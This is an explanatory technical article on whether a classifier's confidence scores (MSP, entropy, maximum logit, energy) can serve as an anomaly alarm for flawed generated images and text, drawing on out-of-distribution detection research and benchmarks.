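# Classifier confidence as an anomaly signal for flawed model outputs

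## What a confidence score is and how it becomes an alarm

A classifier is a program that sorts images or text into categories, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the category it picks. The classifier produces this number with every answer and no extra work, so it is tempting to also use it to check the output of a generative model, a program that makes new images or text.

Suppose an image generator draws a person waving. A hand detector, a separate program that finds hands in pictures, returns the hand's position with a confidence of 0.43. Because this is below a threshold of 0.5, a monitor raises an alarm. A person then looks at the picture, or the system discards it and draws another. This method assumes that any flaw in a drawing will also lower the detector's confidence. Whether it does depends on the flaw and on what the detector's developers trained it to do.

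Researchers already use most of this chain, but to grade generators rather than to raise alarms. In *Annotated Hands for Generative Models*, Yang, Gandhi and Turk (2024) ran MediaPipe, Google's off-the-shelf hand detector, on generated hands and reported both the average confidence and the share of hands that scored 0.9 or more. When they added information about finger positions to one generator's training images, average confidence on its synthetic hands rose from 0.57 to 0.73, but the share scoring at least 0.9 rose only from 36.1% to 36.7%. An alarm triggered by scores below 0.9 would have gone off about as often for the new generator as for the old one. *Hand1000* (2024), which presents another method for generating hands, also uses higher MediaPipe confidence as a sign of a better hand.

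Google's *Hand landmarks detection guide* lists a default minimum confidence of 0.5 for a hand to count as detected. A monitor that uses the default may therefore never receive a low score, only a report that the picture contains no hand.

### Kinds of flaw

Some outputs are malformed, meaning broken in themselves, such as a hand with six fingers or a sentence that collapses into repeated syllables. *HandEval* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fake photograph of a boy under earthquake rubble that circulated widely until people noticed what looked like a sixth finger. The paper sorts malformed hands into six types: missing parts, extra parts, wrong proportions, unnatural bends, fused parts and unrealistic texture.

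Other outputs are sound in themselves but out of place. Yang and colleagues' list of common faults in image generators includes left hands where right hands belong. The equivalent in text would be a competent recipe in the middle of a contract. An output can also be well formed and fit its context but still be wrong, like a hand that holds up three fingers when the user asked for four, or a fluent sentence with the wrong year.

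MediaPipe's design suggests which flaws could affect its score. One model finds palms in the picture, and another places 21 points on a crop around each hand. Those points describe a five-fingered hand, so a sixth finger has no points of its own. A left hand on a right arm can still be well formed, and the crop includes little of the arm to compare it with. The program never receives the user's request, so the score can't reflect that a hand shows three fingers instead of the requested four. The design therefore suggests that malformed hands would lower the score, though perhaps only when they no longer look like hands. Yang and colleagues seem to have met this limit. They added a separate measure of finger proportions because a hand can be recognisable even when its finger segments have the wrong lengths.

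### Task classifiers and flaw detectors

MediaPipe is a task classifier, meaning a classifier or detector trained to name or find content, with no labelled examples of flaws. Google says it trained MediaPipe on about 30,000 real images plus rendered synthetic hands, and mentions no malformed ones. Low confidence from MediaPipe means roughly that the image may not show a hand. A deformed hand could cause that, but so could a blurred one.

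A flaw detector learns from labelled examples of flawed and sound outputs. To build one called HandEval, Wang and colleagues started with photographs of real hands and used HandRefiner, a program designed to repair badly drawn hands, to redraw the good hands badly. This gave them 24,066 pairs of images with the same background and general pose, differing only in the quality of the hand. They then trained a model that handles both images and text to answer "good" or "bad".

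The classifier's answer is now directly about the flaw, but only the kinds of flaw in its training examples. HandEval's training pairs, for example, would not teach it to recognize that a well-drawn hand is on the wrong arm.

### From features to four scores

Inside a typical image classifier the score takes shape in a few steps, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, set out in standard notation. The network first turns the picture *x* into a list of numbers, its features, φ(*x*). ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, has 768 of them. The last layer multiplies the features by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class:

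*z* = *W*φ(*x*) + *b*

The results are the logits, one raw score per class, so a classifier with 1,000 categories has 1,000 logits. They can be negative and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A monitor can read several different scores off the same logits.

- The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the *p*ᵢ. This is what people usually mean by confidence, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made it the standard starting point for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs.
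- Entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. It is near zero when one class has almost everything, so here a high value is the suspicious one. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a close relative of entropy and found that its results tracked those of MSP.
- The maximum logit is the largest *z*ᵢ, before softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it for classifiers with many categories.
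- Energy is the log-sum-exp of the logits, log Σ exp(*z*ᵢ). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, put a minus sign in front, so in their notation familiar inputs have low energy. Without the minus sign, high means familiar, as it does for MSP and the maximum logit.

Suppose a classifier with three categories gives one picture the logits (4, 1, 0) and another (14, 11, 10). For the first picture, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. MSP is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94, and energy is the natural logarithm of 58.3, or 4.07. The second picture's logits are all larger by 10, which multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so MSP is still 0.94.

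| Score | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (14, 11, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy (natural log) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 14 |
| Energy (log-sum-exp) | 4.07 | 14.07 |

MSP and entropy depend only on the gaps between the logits, while the maximum logit and energy also depend on their overall level. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy, and this subtraction cancels the overall level.

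Liu and colleagues argue that the level is worth keeping because ordinary training tends to raise it on inputs like the training data. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, gave an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a picture from SVHN, a collection of digit images that fits none of the ten. No sensible MSP threshold would separate the two pictures, but their log-sum-exp values were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

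MSP can also fail the other way, by dropping on a normal picture. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that large sets of categories include many similar-looking ones, and that the classifier divides its probability among them. If two dog breeds both get a logit of 14 and everything else is far behind, the maximum logit is 14 but MSP is only about 0.5, which sets off an alarm even though the picture shows an ordinary dog.

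### Which answer the confidence belongs to

With only two possible answers, "confidence" has two readings, and it is easy to build an alarm on the wrong one.

Guard models, which are language models that screen text as safe or unsafe, illustrate the problem well. Like a flaw detector, they choose between two labels, although unsafe text may be flawless as writing. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to get a probability from a guard model by applying softmax to only the logits for the two answer words. The score can then be either the probability of "unsafe" or the probability of whichever answer the model chose. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of "unsafe", plotting how it changes as a guard model receives a prompt piece by piece. Liu, Huang and colleagues use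 the probability of the chosen answer because they are studying calibration, or how closely that probability matches how often the chosen answer is right.

Suppose a flaw detector replaces the guard model. If it gives "flawed" a probability of 0.97, its confidence in the chosen answer is 0.97. If it gives "flawed" a probability of 0.03, it chooses "sound", and its confidence is again 0.97. With two answers, confidence can never fall below 0.5. An alarm that sounds when confidence is under 0.6 would therefore react only to outputs whose probability of being flawed is between 0.4 and 0.6, and would miss those that are almost certainly flawed. For a flaw detector, the alarm must sound when the probability of "flawed" is high. Low confidence in the chosen answer is a reason to ask a person rather than sound the alarm.

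HandEval's published score runs from 1 to 5 and equals 1 + 4 × the probability of "good". Wang and colleagues describe it as reflecting the model's confidence in assessing hand quality, which is slightly imprecise because a very low score also means high confidence. A hand that scores 1.12, for example, has a 3% probability of "good", so the model is about as confident as it ever gets that the hand is not good.

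### Unfamiliar inputs

Most of what researchers know about low confidence as a warning comes from the related problem of detecting inputs unlike the classifier's training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a large benchmark for this problem and uses terms common in the field. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In this benchmark, an alarm should catch semantic shift, which means inputs from categories that were not in the classifier's training data. A change in how known categories look is called covariate shift and should not raise an alarm. For example, the classifier should still label a blurry image of a dog as a dog.

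Researchers also divide unfamiliar inputs by how far they are from the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, near-OOD means photographs of other objects, such as apples or bottles, and far-OOD means digits, textures and scenery. Nobody can draw that line cleanly by meaning for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Zhang and colleagues instead drew it by how well existing detectors did on each dataset, so near-OOD inputs are harder to detect partly by definition.

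Flawed outputs don't fit neatly into the distinction between semantic and covariate shift. A six-fingered hand is still a hand, so it is closer to a covariate shift than to a semantic one. A hand detector that stays fully confident in it does well by the benchmark's standard, even though it misses the flaw. A fluent sentence with a wrong date may involve no shift at all. Benchmark results on unfamiliar inputs are therefore only indirect evidence about flawed outputs.

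### Scoring the alarm

Studies in this area often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random anomalous item gets a more anomalous score than a random normal one. Say four normal pictures get confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three anomalous ones get 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50. The anomalous picture has the lower confidence in nine of the twelve possible normal-anomalous pairs, so AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC is the same whichever group is called "positive", as long as the score is reversed along with the labels.

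FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does depend on the labels. Here are made-up confidences for 100 normal and 100 anomalous items:

| Confidence | Normal items | Anomalous items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 80 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 15 | 25 |
| Below 0.6 | 5 | 70 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the anomalous items as positives. To catch 95 of them, the alarm must flag every item scoring below 0.9, including 20 normal ones, so FPR@95 is a false-alarm rate of 20%. In the energy paper, Liu and colleagues treat the normal items as positives. To pass 95 of those, the threshold must drop to 0.6, which lets 30 anomalous items through, so FPR@95 for the same scores is a missed-anomaly rate of 30%.

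The second convention also appears in *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on the test sets for ImageNet classifiers, and more recently in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) gives the two conventions separate names and criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between them without explanation. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund make the same criticism in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023). They list the first version of OpenOOD among the papers that count normal items as positives, so FPR@95 figures from the two versions of that benchmark may not be comparable either.

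A good AUROC does not guarantee a good alarm, because a working monitor needs one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a method that adjusts MSP, on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 99% against Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and 90% against SVHN's images of digits. With a single threshold that passed 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the alarm missed 4% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 51% of the SVHN images.

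## Why confidence falls on some unusual inputs, holds on others and sometimes rises

The ODIN test showed that an alarm can catch one kind of unfamiliar picture and miss another. Confidence depends on how a picture activates the features inside a network, and this can vary widely among unusual pictures. Confidence falls when a picture activates the features weakly or in an odd mixture, stays high when it activates them much as a training picture would, and even rises on some extreme inputs.

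### When confidence falls

Classifier confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones moderately well, although it wasn't designed to. Papers on neural networks often criticize classifiers for staying confident on inputs unlike anything in their training data, but *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs between 75% and 99%, depending on the datasets and the network, where guessing would score 50%. It also reports that methods built specifically to measure uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 points. The paper sets out to explain why confidence works as well as it does.

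Their explanation starts at the last layer. If we leave out the added constants, each logit is a product of two lengths and an angle:

*z*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ| |φ(*x*)| cos θᵢ

*w*ᵢ is the list of weights for class *i*, the bars stand for the length of a vector, and θᵢ is the angle between the class's weights and the picture's features. The length of φ(*x*) measures how strongly the picture triggers the features, and the angle measures how well the mix of features matches the class.

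Take a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks whose three weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. Weakening the features lowers confidence, and so does turning them towards a second class:

| Features of the picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length 3, pointing at "cat" | (3, −1.5, −1.5) | 0.98 |
| Length 1, pointing at "cat" | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.69 |
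| Length 3, halfway between "cat" and "dog" | (1.5, 1.5, −3) | 0.50 |

Pearce and colleagues found that in ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional image classifier, unfamiliar pictures tended to have both shorter features and a worse match to the best-fitting class. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds most strongly to a patch that matches the pattern it has learned. Training keeps the patterns that help to separate the training categories and discards most of the rest. A picture of something else rarely contains many of the learned patterns, so its features are short. The ones it does contain seldom appear in the same combinations as in training pictures, so the match to even the best-fitting class is worse.

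An odd mixture reliably lowers confidence only if the weight vectors are well spread out, as in the example. Researchers tested this by training LeNet, a small early image network, on three of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection and using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. In some runs they froze the last layer's weights in a lopsided arrangement and trained only the rest of the network. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the networks with evenly spread or freely learned weights were good at spotting the clothing. Classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore differ a lot in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

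In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues shrank the digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence were noisy, but all somewhat resembled digits. By this account, a generated hand that has melted into a blob should get a lower score from a hand detector, because little is left for the learned filters to match.

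How far confidence falls depends on the mix of classes in the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions drift towards a constant, which is roughly the best prediction possible without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, this constant gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each would get 10%, so confidence can fall a long way.

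Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on shifted versions, such as sketches of ImageNet's categories. They measured each shift by training a small model to tell the shifted data from the training data. The more easily this model could separate the two, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant prediction. In smaller experiments with rotated digits and noisy photographs, they traced this to signals that shrink as they pass through the layers, until the constants added at each layer dominate the output.

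This drift could make a flaw detector's confidence misleading. If nine in ten of its training examples were sound, the constant answer would be "sound" with a probability of 0.9. The detector could then rate a very strange output as probably sound. Kang and colleagues did not test such a case, but it follows from their definition of the constant. Their trend also describes averages over whole datasets, so a single picture may not follow it. They found exceptions too, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

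### When confidence rises

A classifier can be more confident on some unusual inputs than on its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such inputs always exist for ReLU networks, a very common type, and that confidence on them can be arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof depends on the ReLU, a simple unit that passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. For any given picture, some of these units are on and others are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, everything the network does amounts to multiplying the input by a fixed table of numbers and adding constants:

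*z* = *V x* + *a*

A different pattern of units gives a different *V* and *a*. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions and is linear inside each one. This makes it a piecewise linear function, or more exactly a piecewise affine one.

Now multiply a picture *x* by a growing number α. The input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the logits of two classes *i* and *j* is

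*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ = α(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)·*x* + (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)

where *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the two classes' rows of *V*. The second part is fixed and the first grows with α without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the leading class's probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's *V* contain two identical rows. If two classes had the same row, the gap between them would stop growing and they could share the probability indefinitely. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. When the condition is met, the result holds for almost every starting picture, except in cases of exact ties.

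The effect is easiest to see in a network with no added constants, because multiplying the input by ten then multiplies every logit by ten. Suppose a picture has the logits (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so confidence is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Scaling the picture by ten changes the logits to (20, 10, 0) and raises confidence to 0.99995, although it adds no evidence for the leading class.

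Dividing all the logits by a constant before softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not prevent this, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so after division. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, an older design that compares each input with stored examples, instead give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from their training data. The theorem covers convolutional networks such as ResNet, but not vision transformers such as ViT-B/16, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

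#### What changes when pixels have limits

If 0 stands for black and 1 for white, every pixel value in a valid image lies between 0 and 1, so α cannot grow without limit. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pearce and colleagues add that the usual two-dimensional diagram of the problem, with confidence rising towards the edges, is misleading. Multiplying a training example by a large number is the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions, but it is an odd way to make one from a photograph, and a brighter digit is arguably still the same digit.

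The limits also explain why the theorem does not contradict the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues observed. Their mathematical analysis covers only inputs with a length of at most 1, which excludes the far end of Hein and colleagues' line.

Inputs that make a classifier overconfident are easy to construct, even within the permitted range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then brought the scaled noise back within the permitted range. On every dataset they tried, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, instead used an evolutionary search to produce pictures that people could not recognise but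 that classifiers labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

All of these are inputs that someone went looking for. On ordinary unfamiliar pictures, Hein and colleagues' own measurements mostly show confidence falling. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifier, first with ordinary training and then with a remedy they call ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training):

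| Input | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 other categories | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| SVHN digits | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, the deliberately adjusted noise was the only unusual input that got higher confidence than the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its AUROC was 3.5%, meaning that in almost every pairing of a noise image with a photograph, the noise image got the higher confidence. The other noise looks nothing like a photograph, yet it got higher confidence than real photographs from CIFAR-100, so how strange an input looks to a person is a poor guide to how far confidence will drop.

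ACET adds noise images to the training data. For each one, it searches nearby for the version on which the classifier is most confident, then trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly there. This didn't harm accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.4% compared with 8.9% for ordinary training. Confidence fell to 0.1 on noise, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and also fell sharply on SVHN. But it hardly changed on the CIFAR-100 and classroom photographs. A flawed picture from a modern image generator is much more like those photographs than like noise, so ACET would probably do little to improve a monitor. The theorem also still applies after ACET training. Scaling up noise still brings confidence to 99.9%, although the median factor needed for CIFAR-10 rises from 8.1 to 45.3.

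#### A Bayesian remedy

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, leave the trained network as it is and change how it computes the final probability. A Bayesian network averages its answers over a range of plausible values for each weight, whereas an ordinary network uses a single value. The paper shows that averaging over the last layer's weights alone is enough to reduce overconfidence.

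With two classes, a single logit *m* decides between them, and confidence in the chosen class is 1 / (1 + exp(−|*m*|)). If *v* is the variance of that logit, a measure of how much it changes across the plausible weights, the Bayesian version replaces *m* with approximately

*m* / √(1 + π*v*/8)

Multiplying the features by α multiplies *m* by α and *v* by α². For large α, the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate, so the adjusted logit levels off.

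Suppose *m* = 2 and *v* = 1. The ordinary network gives a confidence of 0.88 and the Bayesian version 0.84. When the features are ten times larger, the ordinary confidence is practically 1 and the Bayesian confidence is 0.959. The Bayesian confidence never passes 0.961, however large the features become. The Bayesian version therefore limits confidence, but in this example it still gives the magnified input more confidence than the original.

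A wider spread of weights lowers the ceiling on confidence, but it also lowers confidence on normal inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to help choose a compromise. The theorem covers only classifiers with two classes, so they rely on experiments for classifiers with more.

In those experiments, the method mainly fixed the failure on magnified inputs, which an image monitor is unlikely to encounter. For a CIFAR-10 classifier given noise scaled up 2,000 times, average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% and AUROC rose from 10.9% to 100%. AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4% on ordinary SVHN images, and from 91.9% to 92.7% on LSUN scene images. With MNIST, the last-layer version failed even on the scaled noise, where confidence was still 99.9%. The method adds little computation, needs no retraining and never changes the predicted class in two-class problems.

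### Overlap matters more than extrapolation

Pearce and colleagues tried to separate how much of the trouble detecting ordinary unfamiliar images comes from confidence that rises too far and how much comes from features that look just like those of a training image. They trained ResNet-18 on five small image datasets in turn, each time using the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy, which they found slightly better than MSP, had an average AUROC of 88.4%.

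Pearce and colleagues then ignored the softmax and looked at where each picture's features fell. The features of training pictures from the same class form clusters, and a density score measures how typical a new picture's features are of those clusters. A picture far outside every cluster gets a poor density score even if its softmax confidence is high. Using this score raised the average AUROC by 4.2 points to 92.6%. They attribute the gain to extrapolation and to overlap between training classes, which makes some normal pictures look uncertain, but they could not separate the two effects. They attribute the remaining 7.4-point shortfall from 100% to feature overlap, meaning unfamiliar pictures whose features land among those of the training pictures.

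The split is an estimate because it assumes that the density score extracts all the relevant information in the features. A better score might have reduced the 7.4 points. The averages also combine very different results. For the classifier trained on clothing, overlap accounted for 1.5 points and the other two causes for 9.7, while for CIFAR-100 the figures were 17.5 and 2.0. Still, overlap was the larger cause for three of the five datasets, including both collections of everyday photographs.

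Features from a richer source can reduce the overlap. When Pearce and colleagues adapted a network already trained on ImageNet to satellite photographs, pets, flowers and two other subjects, entropy reached 99.5% and the density score was close to perfect. But a satellite photograph is easy to tell from a flower. The researchers warn that softmax confidence may do worse on unfamiliar inputs that do not come from a completely unrelated dataset. This warning applies to pictures with small flaws, which closely resemble normal ones.

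### When confidence holds

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that we should expect overlap because of how classifiers learn. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs needs features that differ between the two animals, not features for wings or metal. If an airplane happens to trigger the features that mark a cat, the classifier will label it a cat with high confidence, even though it looks nothing like one.

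Li and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty that a confidence score mixes up. Label uncertainty is about which known category best fits the input, while out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty is about whether the input came from the same source as the training data. Softmax must divide all the probability among the known categories, so it only expresses label uncertainty. Using softmax confidence to detect anomalies assumes that the two uncertainties rise and fall together.

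A classifier can be unsure about an ordinary input as well as confident about an unusual one. Many ImageNet photographs show several things that have their own category, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse, and a classifier can reasonably divide its probability between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from categories outside the usual 1,000. Scores computed from logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They rated the photographs with several labels as almost as anomalous as the unfamiliar ones, even though the former were normal inputs for this classifier.

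Classifiers stayed confident on other unfamiliar images. Those trained on ImageNet were often very confident on the striped surfaces in Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, and every logit-based score did about as well as guessing at detecting these images. In a smaller test, a LeNet trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labeled many photographs of dogs as trucks. Its confidence on dogs covered the same range as its confidence on real trucks, so no threshold could have separated the two.

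Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They set each threshold so that 95% of normal pictures passed, then counted how many unfamiliar pictures also passed. On average, 66.5% passed with MSP, and more than 60% passed with each of entropy, the maximum logit and energy. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP missed 83% of the unfamiliar pictures with ResNet-18 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a far larger model trained on images from across the internet.

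These figures are better than guessing, even though MSP missed most of the unfamiliar pictures. An alarm that flagged 5% of all pictures at random would catch only 5% of the unfamiliar ones. MSP caught about a third, nearly seven times as many, with the same rate of false alarms. Confidence therefore carries some information about unfamiliar inputs, but far too little for a monitor that needs to catch most of them.

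#### The same problem in text

Li and colleagues also tested the language model BART on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was trained on Multi-NLI, which draws its sentences from many genres, and was right on 96.3% of new examples from the same source. Thresholds that passed 95% of those examples also passed 95% to 96% of the pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. For QNLI, which uses questions about Wikipedia articles, the figure is 83% to 88% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text.

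The alarm did no better than a random one on SNLI, but this is weak evidence of a fault. SNLI uses the same three answers as Multi-NLI, so the difference between them is mostly a covariate shift, and a model that stays confident on SNLI's caption sentences may be getting them right. QNLI is a fairer test because its question-and-sentence pairs fit the three answers less well, and the alarm still missed more than four in five of those pairs.

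A single familiar word can keep confidence high even when its meaning has changed. *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction* (Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka, 2026) describes a program that finds biomarkers, measurable signs of disease, in doctors' notes. In a note about breast cancer, the program correctly marked "ER", which stands for estrogen receptor. But in a note about a patient with chest pain who was "admitted to ER", it marked the emergency room as a biomarker with a probability of 0.999. The surrounding words gave some hint of the mistake, though the confidence in "ER" did not. Near the real biomarker, words such as "positive" and "carcinoma" also had small probabilities of belonging to a biomarker, while no other word did near the false one.

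This resembles an output that is out of place, because only the setting makes the label wrong.

#### Missing parts and extra parts

The type of flaw may matter as much as its size. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, which holds that classifiers detect unknown objects mainly because familiar features are absent, not because new ones are present. The paper's own experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this hypothesis. Unrelated pictures were harder to detect when they were shrunk to the right size, which kept more familiar features, than when they were cropped, which broke up the overall scene.

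*COSTARR* (2025) reports that scores based on logits or softmax tend to reject an unknown input that lacks familiar features, but fail to reject one that has unexpected features. It attributes this failure to the last layer, where each class's weights reduce the influence of features that do not matter to that class. An unexpected feature can therefore be present in φ(*x*) but barely affect the logits.

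If this carries over to generated hands, missing and extra fingers would affect a task classifier differently. A missing or fused finger removes something the network has learned to respond to, while a sixth finger leaves the other five in place and adds another finger-like part. Nguyen and colleagues noticed something similar in their unrecognisable pictures, many of which repeated one element. Deleting some of the copies often lowered confidence slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. None of these studies tested hands, and the effect on confidence was small, but it suggests that extra parts could go undetected or even make a flawed picture less likely to be flagged.

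### Impossible, or only not guaranteed?

Li and colleagues call the whole approach of detecting unfamiliar inputs with an ordinary classifier fundamentally flawed, with no easy fix. Their argument supports a narrower conclusion than this may suggest.

If a flawed picture and a sound one produce exactly the same features, they also produce the same logits, so no score or threshold based on the features or logits can tell them apart. Whether two pictures have the same features depends on the classifier and the pictures. The cat-dog example shows that an airplane's features can fall among those of cats, but not that they must.

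To estimate how much information the features lack, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and unfamiliar pictures, which no real monitor could do in advance. On difficult datasets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues conclude that no method using those features could remove the remaining errors. This slightly overstates the result, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot, but the result does show that the information is at least hard to extract. In their tests, larger models with broader training had less of this error, but still had some.

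Li and colleagues say that a dog is clearly distinguishable from cars and trucks, but that training a classifier only on cars and trucks doesn't push it to learn the difference.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the more general question of whether any method trained only on normal data could be sure to work. It defines a method as successful if, as the amount of training data grows, its expected performance approaches the best that its type of model could achieve. This must hold for every combination of normal and unfamiliar data under consideration.

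Fang and colleagues prove that no method can succeed if those combinations are unrestricted. One reason is that the normal and unfamiliar data may overlap, so the same picture could come from either source. They also prove that detection can be impossible when the data do not overlap, because the training data contain no information about where the unfamiliar data will be, and a boundary that works well for one kind may be wrong for another. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a similar result under a weaker definition of success, although several of the earlier negative results become positive under that definition.

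These proofs rule out a method that works for everything, but Fang and colleagues identify conditions under which detection is possible. One case is images whose categories and style both differ clearly from those of the training data. They advise designing different detectors for different situations.

A task classifier used as a monitor may have low confidence on outputs with a given flaw, but this has to be shown for that flaw and that classifier. Low confidence is more likely when the classifier's task depends on the features that the flaw changes. A classifier that counts how many fingers a hand is holding up must learn something about separate fingers, while one that only distinguishes hands from faces can ignore them. But even the finger counter might label a six-fingered hand "five" with high confidence if five is the largest number it was trained on.

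## What benchmarks of unfamiliar inputs show

Only a test can show whether a classifier's confidence falls on a particular flaw. Researchers have run many more such tests on unfamiliar inputs than on flawed ones, and the standard reference point is still the 2016 study by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They tested whether MSP, the probability of the chosen answer, could pick out the answers a classifier gets wrong, and whether it could pick out inputs from a different source than the training data. The experiments covered images, text and speech. These are some of the results:

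| Classifier | Items to pick out | AUROC | Average confidence on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Misread digits | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Wrong answers | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Wrong answers | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews, good or bad | Wrong answers | 82% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Pictures of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
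| Newsgroup posts by topic | Posts on five untaught topics | 75% | 65% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Blog posts | 61% | 93% |

Wrong and unfamiliar items tended to score lower in every test, though only slightly for the blog posts. The ranking of the scores was much more useful than their absolute values. The digit classifier averaged 86% confidence on the digits it misread, but its confidence was nearly always higher on the digits it read correctly. An alarm for scores below 0.5, MediaPipe's default threshold, would probably have caught few of the misread digits.

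The failure on blog posts is less serious than it looks. Blog posts use the same parts of speech as newspaper text and, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, are closer to it in style than tweets are. This is mostly a covariate shift, so the program's confidence may often have been justified.

### A common benchmark

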